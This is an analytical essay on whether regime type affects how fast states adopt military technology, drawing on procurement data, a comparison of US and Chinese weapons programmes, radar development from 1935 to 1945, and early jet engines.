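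The theory has weak foundations, though. In a review symposium in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) praised the evidence but questioned the model. David Lake pointed out that the model also predicts that voters will tax the rich to fund welfare, a prediction that gets little support from studies of actual redistribution. Sales and payroll taxes fall on ordinary earners, and the rich influence policy through donations and the media as well as votes. Lake asked why the model should work for defence if it fails elsewhere. Elizabeth Saunders added that the median voter in most rich democracies pays little attention to foreign policy, which leaves leaders a lot of freedom.

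Caverley's theory is also mainly about differences among democracies. It predicts that an unequal democracy will buy more equipment than an equal one, but does not by itself predict that either will buy more than a dictatorship. Lake supplied that comparison by reversing the model's logic. An autocrat who depends on rich supporters can tax the poor or force them into the army, so autocracies should prefer armies with many soldiers and little equipment. This is plausible for a landowning monarchy but fits the Soviet Union poorly, since its leaders did not answer to rich taxpayers and bought enormous numbers of tanks.

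Tanks and armoured carriers are useful for studying the substitution of equipment for soldiers because analysts can compare the numbers of each. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) examined what determined how mechanised armies were between 1979 and 2001. Mechanisation shows how deeply an army has adopted armoured vehicles. Any link between mechanisation and democracy would have to be separated from the effects of terrain and threat, since tanks are less useful in mountains, and a country whose neighbour has many tanks will want its own whatever its voters think.

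Buying more equipment can also be a mistake. Caverley cites Jason Lyall's observation that democracies tend to fight insurgents abroad, by choice and with heavily equipped forces. Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, partly because they kill more bystanders and learn less from the population. In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, Caverley argues that democracies keep fighting this way because of moral hazard, as the average voter does not pay the full cost.

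Drones appear to offer what these theories say democratic voters want. In a 2011 survey of the world's armed forces, Sauer and Schörnig found 34 countries with medium or heavy drones, mostly unarmed, and 24 of those countries had Polity scores of 6 or more. They argue that drones appeal to democracies because they seem cheap, keep pilots out of danger and are expected to kill fewer civilians.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks because democracies, which made up 71 percent of the owners, were already more than half of all states and included most of the rich ones. Sauer and Schörnig reply that wealth cannot be the full explanation, because even rich states must choose what to fund. The US Army gave up its advanced Comanche helicopter in 2004 and put money into slower, less sophisticated drones. This shows that the Army wanted drones, but a rich autocracy might have made the same choice,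 so one country's decision can't separate the effects of wealth and democracy.

Sauer and Schörnig also doubt that drones deliver the promised benefits. They cite a report that it takes as many as 170 people to fly and repair a single American Predator or Reaper armed drone and process its pictures. In their hurry to protect their troops, NATO countries fielded drones that were immature by earlier standards, and lost many to malfunctions. If fear of casualties sped up adoption here, it did so partly because these countries accepted worse equipment.

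Autocracies are also expected to adopt quickly, but in a different way. Democracies can draw on competitive civilian markets for new ideas, while an authoritarian state can more easily concentrate resources on refining a design it has copied. China based its first few drones on foreign designs and by 2010 was showing around 25 models at arms fairs. Displaying a drone does not mean the military has adopted it, but under this pattern democracies would more often adopt first and autocracies would follow with shorter lags.

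### Smaller budgets

Voters who prefer machines to soldiers may still want less spending on both. Brauner (2014), in *Military Spending and Democracy*, tested whether democracies have a lower military burden, meaning military spending as a share of GDP, using data on up to 112 countries from 1960 to 2000. She measured the burden on a logarithmic scale, controlled for wars, income, population and trade, and used country fixed effects.

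In Brauner's main result, each extra point on the Polity scale is associated with military spending about 2 percent lower as a share of GDP. Over the 20 points from absolute dictatorship to full democracy, the difference is 0.40 on the log scale. She reports this as 40 percent, which is an approximation. Because e^(−0.40) is 0.67, a full democracy spends about a third less of its GDP on the military than an absolute dictatorship.

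The size of the gap depends on the data and the controls. When Brauner added controls for each year, it fell to about a quarter. With year controls, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures for 1988 to 2000, which she considers the best available, gave an estimate of −0.010 per Polity point with a standard error of 0.006, which is not statistically significant. A cruder measure, which sorts countries into autocracies, semi-democracies and democracies, gave a significant gap in the Stockholm data but not in the combined data with year controls. All her estimates are in the same direction, so democracies probably do spend a smaller share, but a third is near the high end.

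Military spending could also affect regime type. Brauner found that past changes in democracy helped predict changes in military spending, but past changes in spending did not help predict democracy. This makes it less likely that spending drives regime type, though a third factor, such as improved relations with a rival, could still change both.

A democracy that spends a smaller share of its GDP on defence can still buy as many weapons as a dictatorship, or more. For example, a democracy with a GDP of $2 trillion that spends 3 percent on its forces has a budget of $60 billion, while a dictatorship with half that GDP that spends 4.5 percent has $45 billion. According to Caverley, democracies accounted for 17 of the world's 20 largest defence budgets in the early 2010s. Dictators also spend some of their extra money on keeping officers loyal, for instance through pay rises, which does not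 speed up the adoption of new weapons.

The effect on adoption dates is therefore likely to be small for cheap weapons and larger for expensive ones. Hariri and Wingender control for material capabilities, which include military spending, so their estimate for democracy leaves out part of this effect.

### From requirement to delivery

The usual explanation for slow adoption in democracies is their procurement rules, which govern how a state buys equipment. In the United States, a military service first writes a requirement, which describes what the weapon must do. The Pentagon then has to add the programme to its budget, which it starts preparing about two years before it can spend the money. Congress votes on the money every year, often late. When it votes late, the Pentagon usually runs on temporary funding, under which it generally can't start new programmes.

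Companies compete for military contracts, and a loser can protest the award. In February 2008 the US Air Force chose Northrop Grumman and its European partner to build a new refuelling aircraft. Boeing protested, government auditors upheld the complaint, and the Air Force ran the competition again. Boeing won in February 2011, so the dispute delayed production by three years.

More checks follow during development. If a programme's cost per unit rises 25 percent above the current estimate or 50 percent above the original one, the Nunn–McCurdy law requires the Pentagon to cancel it or certify to Congress that it is essential. Before a major weapon enters full production, an independent testing office must report whether it works in realistic conditions.

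The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years, longer than the year before. The assessment covers 104 programmes with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion, according to Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s Slow, Costly Weapons Status Quo*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders had repeatedly promised to go faster, and that several delayed programmes had not set new delivery dates.

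The twelve-year figure is the whole length of a programme, including delays. It covers the most expensive programmes, such as missiles, ships and aircraft, and includes expected dates for unfinished weapons. A rifle or a small drone takes much less time.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does not mainly blame auditing for slow adoption. In a separate report in June 2026, it found that the Pentagon often measures success by money spent rather than capability delivered, whereas leading companies develop products in steps and increase investment as each step works. Congress gave the Pentagon a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, which should take no more than five years. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, nearly half of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started before their technology was mature. These programmes skipped some paperwork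 but then had to wait for engineering work to be completed.

Later reforms may not change this soon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, gives the same 12-year average and warns that the services' changes to how they set requirements and manage groups of programmes may not meet their goals.

Lawmakers and interest groups can also keep the wrong weapons in service. In his review of Caverley's book, Christopher Coyne described how Northrop Grumman used lobbyists to save one version of its Global Hawk surveillance drone, despite its operating flaws and the wish of some in the Air Force to stop buying it. Money spent this way is not available for newer weapons. Congress also blocked the Air Force for years from retiring the A-10, a 1970s attack aircraft.

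At other times, democratic pressure has sped up the same system. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of roadside bombs. Officials at home preferred to add armour to existing trucks and did not act on the request for well over a year. As deaths mounted, newspapers and members of Congress called for the vehicles. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them his top procurement priority, and little more than a year later thousands were in Iraq. Fear of casualties sped up adoption in this case, but only after news of the casualties had reached the public. The vehicles also needed no new technology, which would have taken longer to develop even under pressure.

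### How much faster China buys

In China, the Communist Party's leader chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and oversees their equipment. State-owned companies build most major weapons. The national legislature approves total defence spending but does not vote on particular weapons, so no legislator can delay a fighter jet to protect jobs in a home district. A programme the top leadership wants can get money for many years without annual budget disputes. The armed forces still hold trials and have their own bidding rules, and rival state companies compete for some contracts.

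In 2022 Cameron Holt, the general then in charge of contracting for the US Air Force, made the best-known comparison, saying that China was acquiring high-end weapons five to six times faster than the United States. He was arguing for faster American contracting and did not base the figure on a published count of programmes. Such a count is hard to make outside China because China seldom announces when a programme starts. Congress pays auditors to collect the equivalent American data.

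Some milestones are visible in both countries, such as an aircraft's first flight, a ship's launch, and the date the service accepts either one. The table compares the two countries' stealth fighters and the only two aircraft carriers with electromagnetic catapults, which can launch heavier aircraft than a ramp can.

| Weapon | First flight or launch | In service | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
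| J-20 fighter (China) | January 2011 | September 2017 | 6.7 |
| F-22 fighter (US) | September 1997 | December 2005 | 8.3 |
| F-35A fighter (US) | December 2006 | August 2016 | 9.6 |
| *Fujian* carrier (China) | June 2022 | November 2025 | 3.4 |
| *Gerald R. Ford* carrier (US) | November 2013 | July 2017 | 3.7 |

By this measure, China took between a fifth and a third less time than the United States over its fighter, and the two countries took about equally long over their carriers. The F-22's time is counted from the first development aircraft, but a prototype had flown in 1990. Counting from the prototype gives 15 years, more than twice as long as the J-20 took. None of these comparisons shows a fivefold difference.

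The table leaves out the design work before the first flight, where China may save the most time or may simply hide how long it takes. The countries could also mean different things by "in service". The *Ford*'s weapons elevators did not all work when the Navy commissioned it, and the ship first deployed only in 2022. China publishes no equivalent record of the *Fujian*'s faults. Five comparisons can't settle the matter, but they suggest that China finishes similar weapons somewhat faster, and that a claim of five or six times faster is too high for these weapons.

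Holt's claim would be easier to defend if it were about how much equipment a state fields. China has built warships faster than American shipyards can, and its navy now has more ships than any other. Much of that advantage comes from its huge commercial shipbuilding industry.

A country can finish its programmes faster and still adopt later. The American F-22 entered service almost 12 years before China's J-20, and the carrier *Ford* more than eight years before the *Fujian*. A country that takes 12 years to develop a weapon still has an adoption lag of zero if it fields the weapon first. A follower can study the leader's weapon to learn which ideas worked, so its programme should be shorter under any government. Some of China's speed probably comes from this, and it will lose that advantage if it takes the lead.

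### Fast and slow in one democracy

The United States used to field new missiles much faster. The US Navy got approval for its own solid-fuel missile, Polaris, in December 1956, and a submarine went on patrol with it in November 1960. The Pentagon approved the land-based Minuteman missile in February 1958, and the first ones were on alert in October 1962. Each took less than five years and needed new engines, guidance and launch methods. The US Air Force signed the development contract for Minuteman's replacement, the Sentinel, in September 2020 and planned to have it in service in 2029. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost 81 percent above the earlier estimate and expected a delay of several years.

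The United States held elections, had a free press and needed Congress to vote the money in both periods, so regime type can't explain the difference. Several other things changed. Defence spending fell from about a tenth of GDP in the late 1950s to about 3 percent now. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 frightened Congress into paying for several missile programmes at once, so that one failure would not stop the rest. Weapons have also become more complicated, mostly because of their software and electronics.

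Much of the oversight was introduced after the fast programmes. In 1969 the Pentagon set up formal reviews at each stage of development. Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy rules in 1982, created the independent testing office in 1983, and in 1984 passed the law under which a protest normally stops work on a contract. A democracy can waive these rules for an urgent need or repeal them. The delays come from particular laws, which differ between democracies.

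People remember the fast programmes of the 1950s, but others were slow or ran into trouble. The B-52 bomber took nine years from contract to service. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew. The manufacturer of the F-102 fighter built production tooling before tests were complete, and the prototype then could not exceed the speed of sound in level flight. The manufacturer had to reshape the aircraft and scrap much of the tooling.

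Defenders of oversight say slow rules exist to catch weapons that don't work before troops have to depend on them. Their best example is the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the US Army pushed through on an accelerated schedule. It performed so badly in realistic tests that the defence secretary cancelled it in 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion and received some 50 guns. The decision was probably right, but adoption data don't include it.

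China has had trouble with the quality of its purchases too. The Party expelled Li Shangfu, who had run the military's equipment department before he became defence minister, for bribery in June 2024. The Party can punish officials harshly, but it investigated years after the purchases, and no outside tester or newspaper was free to report problems earlier.

The strongest recent evidence for defenders of weapons testing comes from the United States, which has cut back its testing. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports auditors' finding that staff cuts let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and whether they survive attack. The cuts may speed up some adoption, but they leave troops to discover problems that testers would have found.

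## Radar, 1935 to 1945

Radar, which uses radio waves to detect aircraft and ships, is a better test than recent American and Chinese weapons programmes, where secrecy limits the evidence and there are only two countries to compare. Two democracies and three autocracies worked on radar during the 1930s, mostly without knowing how far the others had got. All five then fought in a war that showed how useful their work was.

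### How early radar worked

A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves. An aircraft in the way reflects a little of the energy, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an aircraft about 150 kilometres away, since the pulse has to go out and come back. The antennas also show the aircraft's direction, more precisely when the waves are short. Several countries began with a simpler method, in which a transmitter sent a continuous wave to a distant receiver and an aircraft crossing between them disturbed the signal. This method could detect an aircraft but gave a poor idea of where it was.

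Air defences must act on radar reports quickly to stop a bomber. If a report takes ten minutes to reach a fighter squadron, a bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour has moved 50 kilometres. The echo alone doesn't show whose aircraft it is, and two stations may report one raid as two. Somebody has to compare the reports, identify the aircraft, choose a squadron and keep telling the pilots where to fly. Anti-aircraft gunners need the same service with more exact figures. Radar therefore belongs among the innovations that require a lot of reorganisation in Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

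### Five countries compared

Most of the dates in the table come from *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study prepared for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. An integrated air defence here means an organisation that combines radar reports and uses them to direct fighters and guns.

| Country | First detection of aircraft by radio (first with pulses) | First set in service | Network on entering the war | First integrated air defence |
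|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (democracy) | 1930 (1934) | 1940 | Six mobile warning sets on Oahu, others in Panama and on ships | 1943, on warships |
| Soviet Union (autocracy) | 1934 (1937) | 1939 | Six to twelve pulsed sets | Moscow and Leningrad only, 1941–42 |
| Britain (democracy) | 1935 (1935) | 1937 | 18 linked stations | 1939 |
| Germany (autocracy) | 1936 (1936) | By March 1939 | Eight long-range sets, in a line still under construction | 1944 |
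| Japan (autocracy) | 1936 or 1938 (1941) | 1941 | About 120 crude continuous-wave sets | None by 1945 |

The order in the first column does not follow regime type. An autocracy comes between the two democracies, and the country that noticed the effect first was fourth to put sets into service. The two democracies have the earliest dates for pulsed sets, but Germany was less than a year behind Britain and soon had better equipment. Some entries are uncertain. Accounts of Japan's first detection differ by two years. The history site Weapons and Warfare puts the number of Soviet pulsed sets in June 1941 at six, while another account puts factory production at twelve.

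The last column seems to give more support to the idea that democracies adopt faster, since Britain comes first and Japan never finishes. But the Soviet Union was defending two cities with radar before the American fleet had anything comparable, and Germany had a unified system only a year after the United States.

### How Britain joined its stations together

In 1934 researchers at the Air Ministry concluded that Britain had no adequate way to warn of bombers, and asked for a committee of outside scientists. It first met on 28 January 1935 under the chemist Henry Tizard. One early idea was a death ray. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, found that it would need far too much power, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins proposed using radio to find aircraft instead. On 26 February a bomber flew through the beam of a BBC transmitter, and a receiver in a van detected it from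 about eight miles away.

Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of research, provided £12,300 at once. In December the Treasury added £60,000 for five stations to guard the Thames Estuary, and by September 1939 the ministry had placed radar contracts worth £10 million. The project was secret, so newspapers and most members of Parliament could not debate it. A democracy could therefore move at a speed that, according to the argument from unchecked power, only an autocracy can reach.

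By the summer of 1940 Britain had 30 Chain Home stations along its coast, which sent long radio waves out to sea. Another 31 stations, Chain Home Low, used shorter waves to detect aircraft flying beneath the main beams. When a raid approached, operators estimated its distance, direction, height and size, and telephoned the figures to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London.

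Staff in the filter room compared the radar stations' reports. Chain Home measured distance better than direction, so they could place a raid where the distances from two stations crossed. They threw out reports that were probably wrong, used signals from British fighters to distinguish them from enemy aircraft, and gave each raid a single track. They passed the tracks to Fighter Command's groups, which each defended a region, and to the sectors within each group. According to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, the group and sector controllers then sent up the fighters. A sector controller talked to the pilots by radio until they could see the bombers. A report could travel from a radar station to a sector in as little as four minutes, while a bomber flew about 20 kilometres. Lynch (2019) calls this system the world's first integrated air defence system.

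Britain's air defence system worked in 1940 because earlier trials and exercises had exposed its failures. Dowding and Tizard sponsored trials at Biggin Hill airfield, starting in August 1936, to see how close to a bomber a controller could guide a fighter. They expected the trials to take a few months, but the procedures for sorting reports and directing pilots proved inadequate, and the trials went on for two years. Dowding insisted that officers and civilian scientists work side by side. From early 1938 fighters practised intercepting unsuspecting KLM and Lufthansa airliners. During the 1939 exercises scientists noticed that controllers often lost track of a raid when it passed from one section to another, and recommended that one officer do nothing but follow it.

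This is the kind of error correction that Kroenig and others expect of democracies. Yet under the same government, the War Office, which ran the British Army, wanted scientists "to do what they were told" and had no interest in their opinions on how to use the new equipment, according to the historian Louis Brown. It spent heavily on radar for anti-aircraft guns, but nobody worked out how to pass the readings to the guns, and crews had to improvise links during the first month of the Battle of Britain.

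The system also failed against night raids for months. During an attack on Birmingham in November 1940, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air, and the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for every bomber it shot down. Then inland radar stations began guiding individual fighters, which carried better radar sets of their own, and the figure fell to 47.

Sources disagree about how much radar contributed to Britain's victory in 1940. Invention & Technology credits Britain's survival to its use of radar and says no other nation had recognised the technology's possibilities between the wars. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* treats radar's decisive role as a myth, along with the belief that Germany saw its military value only after 1940. The paper is clearly right about Germany, whose warships carried radar before the war. Radar was also not the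 only cause of the British victory, because the RAF gained time to recover when Germany switched from bombing airfields to bombing London in September 1940. Without radar, though, Fighter Command would have had to keep tired pilots on patrol and guess where to send them.

### Better sets in Germany

The German Navy's radar grew out of the work of Rudolf Kühnhold, a Navy researcher. The electronics company Telefunken turned him down in 1934, so he helped set up a new firm, GEMA. In February 1936 a GEMA set detected an aircraft 28 kilometres away, and in April the Navy decided to equip all its cruisers and battleships with a set for finding ships. GEMA's aircraft-warning set became the Freya. Telefunken independently produced the Würzburg, which gave a target's height as well as its distance and direction. It remained the best radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns until 1942 or 1943. The Office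 of the Secretary of Defense judges that the German prototypes of 1939 were better than almost anything in Britain, where Chain Home was already out of date.

On 4 September 1939 British bombers attacked Wilhelmshaven. German radar detected them, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. When the bombers came back on 18 December, the defenders used the radar warning, and only 10 of 24 aircraft returned to Britain. At least at this one port, German officers needed only about three months to learn from a failure.

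Germany did not build radar into a national air defence system. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, treated radar as a replacement for ground observers and connected the sets to the observers' telephone network, which was too slow and too small for the extra traffic. Each air district defended its own targets, and there was no filter room to reconcile reports. At night, a controller might send fighters towards the expected path of a British raid, hear from observers that aircraft were overhead, and unknowingly send more fighters to attack the first ones.

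From 1941 the Luftwaffe used the Würzburg radar to guide fighters as well as guns. The method needed a Freya radar to give warning, one Würzburg to follow the bomber and another to follow the fighter, so that a controller could direct the fighter to the bomber. It worked, but the factories could not make enough sets, and in spring 1942 only a third of anti-aircraft guns had the new radar. The warning system, the guns and the fighters did not come under a single headquarters in Berlin until February 1944. Germany had nearly closed the technical gap by the end of that year, but by then it did not have enough aircraft to use the new sets.

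### Pearl Harbor

The United States made the same mistake as the defenders of Wilhelmshaven, with much worse consequences. On the morning of 7 December 1941, one of the Army's six mobile radar sets on Oahu picked up the Japanese attack force almost 150 miles away. The operators reported it to an information centre at Fort Shafter and went on tracking it for nearly half an hour, until it was 20 miles from the island.

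The centre's job was to plot such reports and direct fighters, but only two people were on duty. The radar could not distinguish American aircraft from others, and the Army had not set approach lanes for its own flights. The senior officer, who had stood one watch there before, decided that the echoes were a group of American B-17 bombers and did not telephone the fighter wing. A call might not have helped much, because at the Army's level of alert the fighters could not have taken off quickly.

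The US Army had had radar in service for over a year when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so late adoption does not explain its failure there. The Army also had access to British advice. In September 1940 Henry Tizard had led a mission to Washington that shared British secrets, including the cavity magnetron, a small device that made powerful short-wave radar possible. American officers at new schools were already teaching British methods of directing fighters. The historian Timothy Wolters calls the arrangements on Oahu "almost predestined for failure", because nobody had built the organisation that radar needed. Elections and a free press had not led the United States to build one in peacetime.

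The US Navy learned how to use radar through combat. Off Guadalcanal in late 1942, its ships had more and better radar than the Japanese but still suffered heavy losses in five night battles. In January 1943 it ordered every ship to have a combat information centre, a single place to collect and judge reports from radar and other sources. In October 1944 these centres helped American commanders destroy a Japanese force at night in the Surigao Strait.

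### Arrests and rivalries

Politics harmed radar development in the Soviet Union. The army's artillery department paid for a trial in Leningrad that detected a seaplane on 3 January 1934, more than a year before the British test. In the air defence forces, a young engineer named Pavel Oshchepkov also championed the technology. In 1935 the Red Army's signals institute reported that detecting aircraft by radio was unrealistic, but Mikhail Tukhachevsky, then in charge of armaments, kept the work going.

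Stalin purged Tukhachevsky in June 1937. Oshchepkov went to a labour camp for ten years, and the signals institute that had dismissed the idea took over his laboratory's equipment. His laboratory had promised a powerful transmitter to physicists in Leningrad, who in April had made the first Soviet detection with pulses, using a weak, improvised one. The physicists now had to build the powerful transmitter themselves, and they did not solve the remaining problems until the summer of 1938.

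The arrests probably delayed this project by several months, though the promised transmitter was already in trouble before them. Other delays were unrelated to the purge. The director of another leading laboratory preferred continuous waves and stopped its work on pulses in 1935. A factory asked an unacceptable price for the first prototype. After the German invasion, evacuating the laboratories and factories took another five months, and in 1942 they produced only 53 of the improved warning sets. *Development of the First Soviet Three-Coordinate L-Band Pulsed Radar in Kharkov* (Kostenko, Nosich and Tishchenko, 2001) describes a team in Ukraine whose military work gave it some protection while the secret police arrested colleagues. The team tested a promising radar before the war, but it never went into mass production, and the team had to flee to Central Asia in 1941.

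*Weapons and Warfare* blames the Soviet lag in radar on both the purges and feuds among more than a dozen agencies, and warns that most accounts come from participants with a stake in the story. It also suggests that giving radar low priority was defensible, because Germany sent few heavy bombers east and the Red Army needed tank radios more than warning radar.

Japan's failure had more to do with rivalry. Its army and navy answered to the emperor rather than the cabinet, so no minister could make them cooperate. They ran separate radar programmes and warning networks, and gave their aircraft identification devices that worked on different frequencies. Manufacturers needed permission to tell one service about the other's sets. Civilian engineers did not hear how their equipment performed in combat and could not visit it in the field.

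The Japanese services had little interest in radar before 1939. A Japanese professor, Yagi Hidetsugu, had invented an antenna in 1926 that Britain and the United States used for radar, and the Japanese military learned of this from British equipment captured at Singapore. Japan also had perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the researchers that American experts thought a full programme required, and too few good vacuum tubes. Cooperation between the services would not have made up for these shortages.

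Military services competed over radar in democracies as well as autocracies. The German Navy hid its Freya radar from the Luftwaffe until July 1938, the Royal Navy insisted on its own radar laboratory, and the American services developed their sets separately. But the democracies had people who could bring the work together. In Britain, Tizard's committee did this. In the United States, Vannevar Bush, who ran a scientific foundation, took a one-page plan for a national research committee to President Roosevelt in June 1940, and Roosevelt approved it immediately. The committee soon set up a central radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which produced 150 systems during the war. The two democracies had central direction in radar, which people usually credit to autocracies, while the German and Japanese programmes remained divided for most of the war.

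### Who feared bombers

Geography and strategy explain much of the rest. Bombs had fallen on British cities in the First World War, and Cortes (2026) describes Britain by the mid-1930s as outnumbered in the air and defenceless against bomber fleets. The historian David Zimmerman traces Britain's search for early warning back to the giant concrete mirrors it had already built to catch the sound of approaching aircraft. Radar also suits an island, because raiders have to cross open water, where the stations have a clear view.

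Germany expected to attack, and its navy planned to hunt merchant ships. The navy quickly adopted radar for finding them but never put its excellent aircraft-warning set on its warships. Japan's admirals relied on superb optical instruments and night torpedo attacks, and feared that radar signals would give their ships away. Accounts differ on how much Japan's preference for attack explains its slow adoption of radar. David Evans and Mark Peattie consider the link possible but impossible to demonstrate, while American investigators after the war mostly blamed a high command that had not understood what radar could do.

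Comparing Germany with itself over time helps to separate threat from regime. Germany remained the same dictatorship after heavy British raids began in March 1942, but its behaviour changed. In May the Luftwaffe put radar development under central control. After recovering a British bombing radar from a wreck in February 1943, German engineers had a copy ready to test within six months. This agrees with Hariri and Wingender's finding that war speeds up adoption even when each country is compared only with itself. Germany still took two years to unify its defences, which is harder to explain by threat alone.

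France was a democracy with at least as much reason as Britain to fear German bombers, but this was not enough to produce a system like Britain's. Its engineers began testing aircraft detection by radio early in the 1930s, yet it entered the war with lines of continuous-wave equipment that could not guide fighters properly, and the air defence staff had shown little interest in the data. The navy's one powerful pulsed station, on an island near Toulon, was in action for a week in June 1940 before the armistice.

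Brown's history emphasizes the feuds between services, which occurred under every type of government. Alan Beyerchen argues in *From radio to radar* (2012, first published in 1996) that the timing of an innovation depends on whether laymen can imagine its uses. Dowding, who later commanded the fighters that depended on radar, could imagine them. The War Office failed to do so in the same years, even though it answered to the same cabinet and voters.

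## Jet engines, 1930 to 1950

Britain and Germany both sent jet fighters into action in July 1944, and Hariri and Wingender list them as joint first adopters. But Germany flew its first jet aircraft 21 months before Britain and built about nine times as many jet engines during the war. Supporters of the argument from unchecked power could cite both facts as evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union started later, and both relied on British engines to catch up.

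### How a turbojet works

A propeller loses efficiency as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so engineers in the 1930s could see that there was a limit to how fast propeller fighters could fly. A turbojet needs no propeller. Its compressor squeezes air into a combustion chamber, where fuel burns continuously. The hot gas spins a turbine, a wheel of small blades that drives the compressor through a shaft, and then leaves the back of the engine as a fast jet.

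If the small mass of the fuel is ignored, the thrust is

*thrust = air taken in per second × (exhaust speed − flight speed)*

If an engine takes in 20 kilograms of air a second and expels it 440 metres a second faster than the aircraft is flying, it produces 8,800 newtons of thrust. The main German wartime jet engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, produced about that much.

The turbine blades were the hardest part to make. A piston engine's cylinders are exposed to flame only briefly before cool air enters, but turbine blades are constantly in gas at 700°C or more while the wheel's spin pulls them outwards. This makes the metal slowly stretch, or creep, and a blade that stretches too far can break or hit the casing. Running the engine cooler protects the blades but reduces thrust.

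Alloys rich in nickel and chromium resist creep best, and Britain had one called Nimonic. According to Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the Allied blockade left Germany short of both metals, and Germany's early Jumo 004s rarely ran for more than ten hours before ground crews had to replace them.

### Four countries' dates

Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. His company, Power Jets, first ran an engine in April 1937, and a Gloster test aircraft flew with one on 15 May 1941. The government gave production to the car maker Rover because, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*, the established engine makers were fully occupied with piston engines. Whittle thought Rover's changes to his design were unsound, and the two sides quarrelled until Rolls-Royce took over the work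 in 1943. The twin-engined Gloster Meteor first flew that March.

In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain took his own design to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. They ran a demonstration engine in 1937, and a Heinkel aircraft made the world's first turbojet flight in August 1939. Heinkel flew a jet fighter in April 1941, but the Air Ministry cancelled it two years later. Junkers made Germany's mass-produced engine, the Jumo 004, which first ran in October 1940. Two of them powered the Messerschmitt 262 fighter on its first successful jet flight, on 18 July 1942.

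The United States had no turbojet of its own, and in June 1940 the National Academy of Sciences declared the idea technically infeasible. Britain shared Whittle's design in 1941, and General Electric ran its version in April 1942. Bell built a fighter around that engine, but it was too slow for combat. Lockheed's much better P-80 first flew in January 1944 with a British-built engine, but American units received it too late to fight in the war.

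| Country | First engine run | First jet aircraft flight | First jet fighter unit | Jet engines built by 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (democracy) | April 1937 | May 1941 | July 1944 | 745 |
| Germany (autocracy) | 1937 | August 1939 | July 1944 | About 6,500 |
| United States (democracy) | April 1942 | October 1942 | 1945 | 296 |
| Soviet Union (autocracy) | About 1945 | April 1946 | 1947 | None in series |

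The British and American engine totals come from Professional Engineering's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*. The table shows that Germany's lead in flight had disappeared by the time either country had a combat-ready unit. Its lead in production was much larger and needs a separate explanation.

### Who pushed the German jet

A private manufacturer, not the state, was behind the first jet flight. Heinkel paid for much of Ohain's work himself and had 295 people on it by April 1941, according to Budrass (2018), *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*. That was almost as many as Power Jets employed.

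In February 1939 the German Air Ministry planned to spend about £2.3 million on turbojets and rocket engines in 1940 and 1941, while Power Jets received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. The German figure is a plan and includes rockets, so the gap in turbojet spending could be smaller. Budrass thinks the ministry was willing to pay because German designers understood earlier than the British how badly propellers would perform at high speed. Willy Messerschmitt told the ministry in March 1938 that he would not use a bigger piston engine in his fighters even if he had one.

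Germany's leaders were much less consistent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering's Big Bungle* (2008) puts most of the blame for the late arrival of German jets on Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe. In February 1940 he ordered jet development stopped because he expected the war to be over by 1941, and only about 35 engineers remained on the programme. That number can't have been true of the whole industry for long, given the size of Heinkel's staff a year later. Junkers first ran its engine eight months after the order, so the firms seem to have largely carried on despite it.

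Göring had also put Ernst Udet, a First World War ace, in charge of technical development, partly because Udet was such a bad manager that he posed no threat to him. Udet killed himself in November 1941. His successor, Erhard Milch, at first preferred a new piston-engined fighter, as did Messerschmitt, who was making good money from his existing one. Milch changed his mind in spring 1943 after Adolf Galland, who commanded the fighter force, flew the jet and praised it. Even then, Budrass writes, the armaments minister Albert Speer held back resources from the Messerschmitt 262 to make Milch look bad in front of Hitler. Hitler had unchecked power and could have ended these disputes, but he did not.

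Britain did not make the jet engine a high priority either. In February 1940 its government decided to produce the turbojet, but only if this did not disrupt piston engine production. Budrass thinks the project sped up significantly only after the Allies met German jets in combat. Britain could wait because its piston engines were better than Germany's and it had the resources to build them in quantity.

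### Why Germany built so many

Hermione Giffard, a historian of technology, argues that Germany mass-produced jet engines because it lacked the resources to make and improve piston engines. In her account, the Luftwaffe would otherwise have kept using piston engines, as the RAF did. The jet engine was a simpler substitute that needed fewer skilled workers and less scarce metal, so Germany adopted it quickly even though it was worse in some important respects.

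Russell reports the main figures from Giffard's book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* in a review of the same name. A Jumo 004 took 700 hours of labour, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, though BMW had cut the time for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. Britain's first production jet engine, the Rolls-Royce Welland, took many times longer to make than the Jumo 004.

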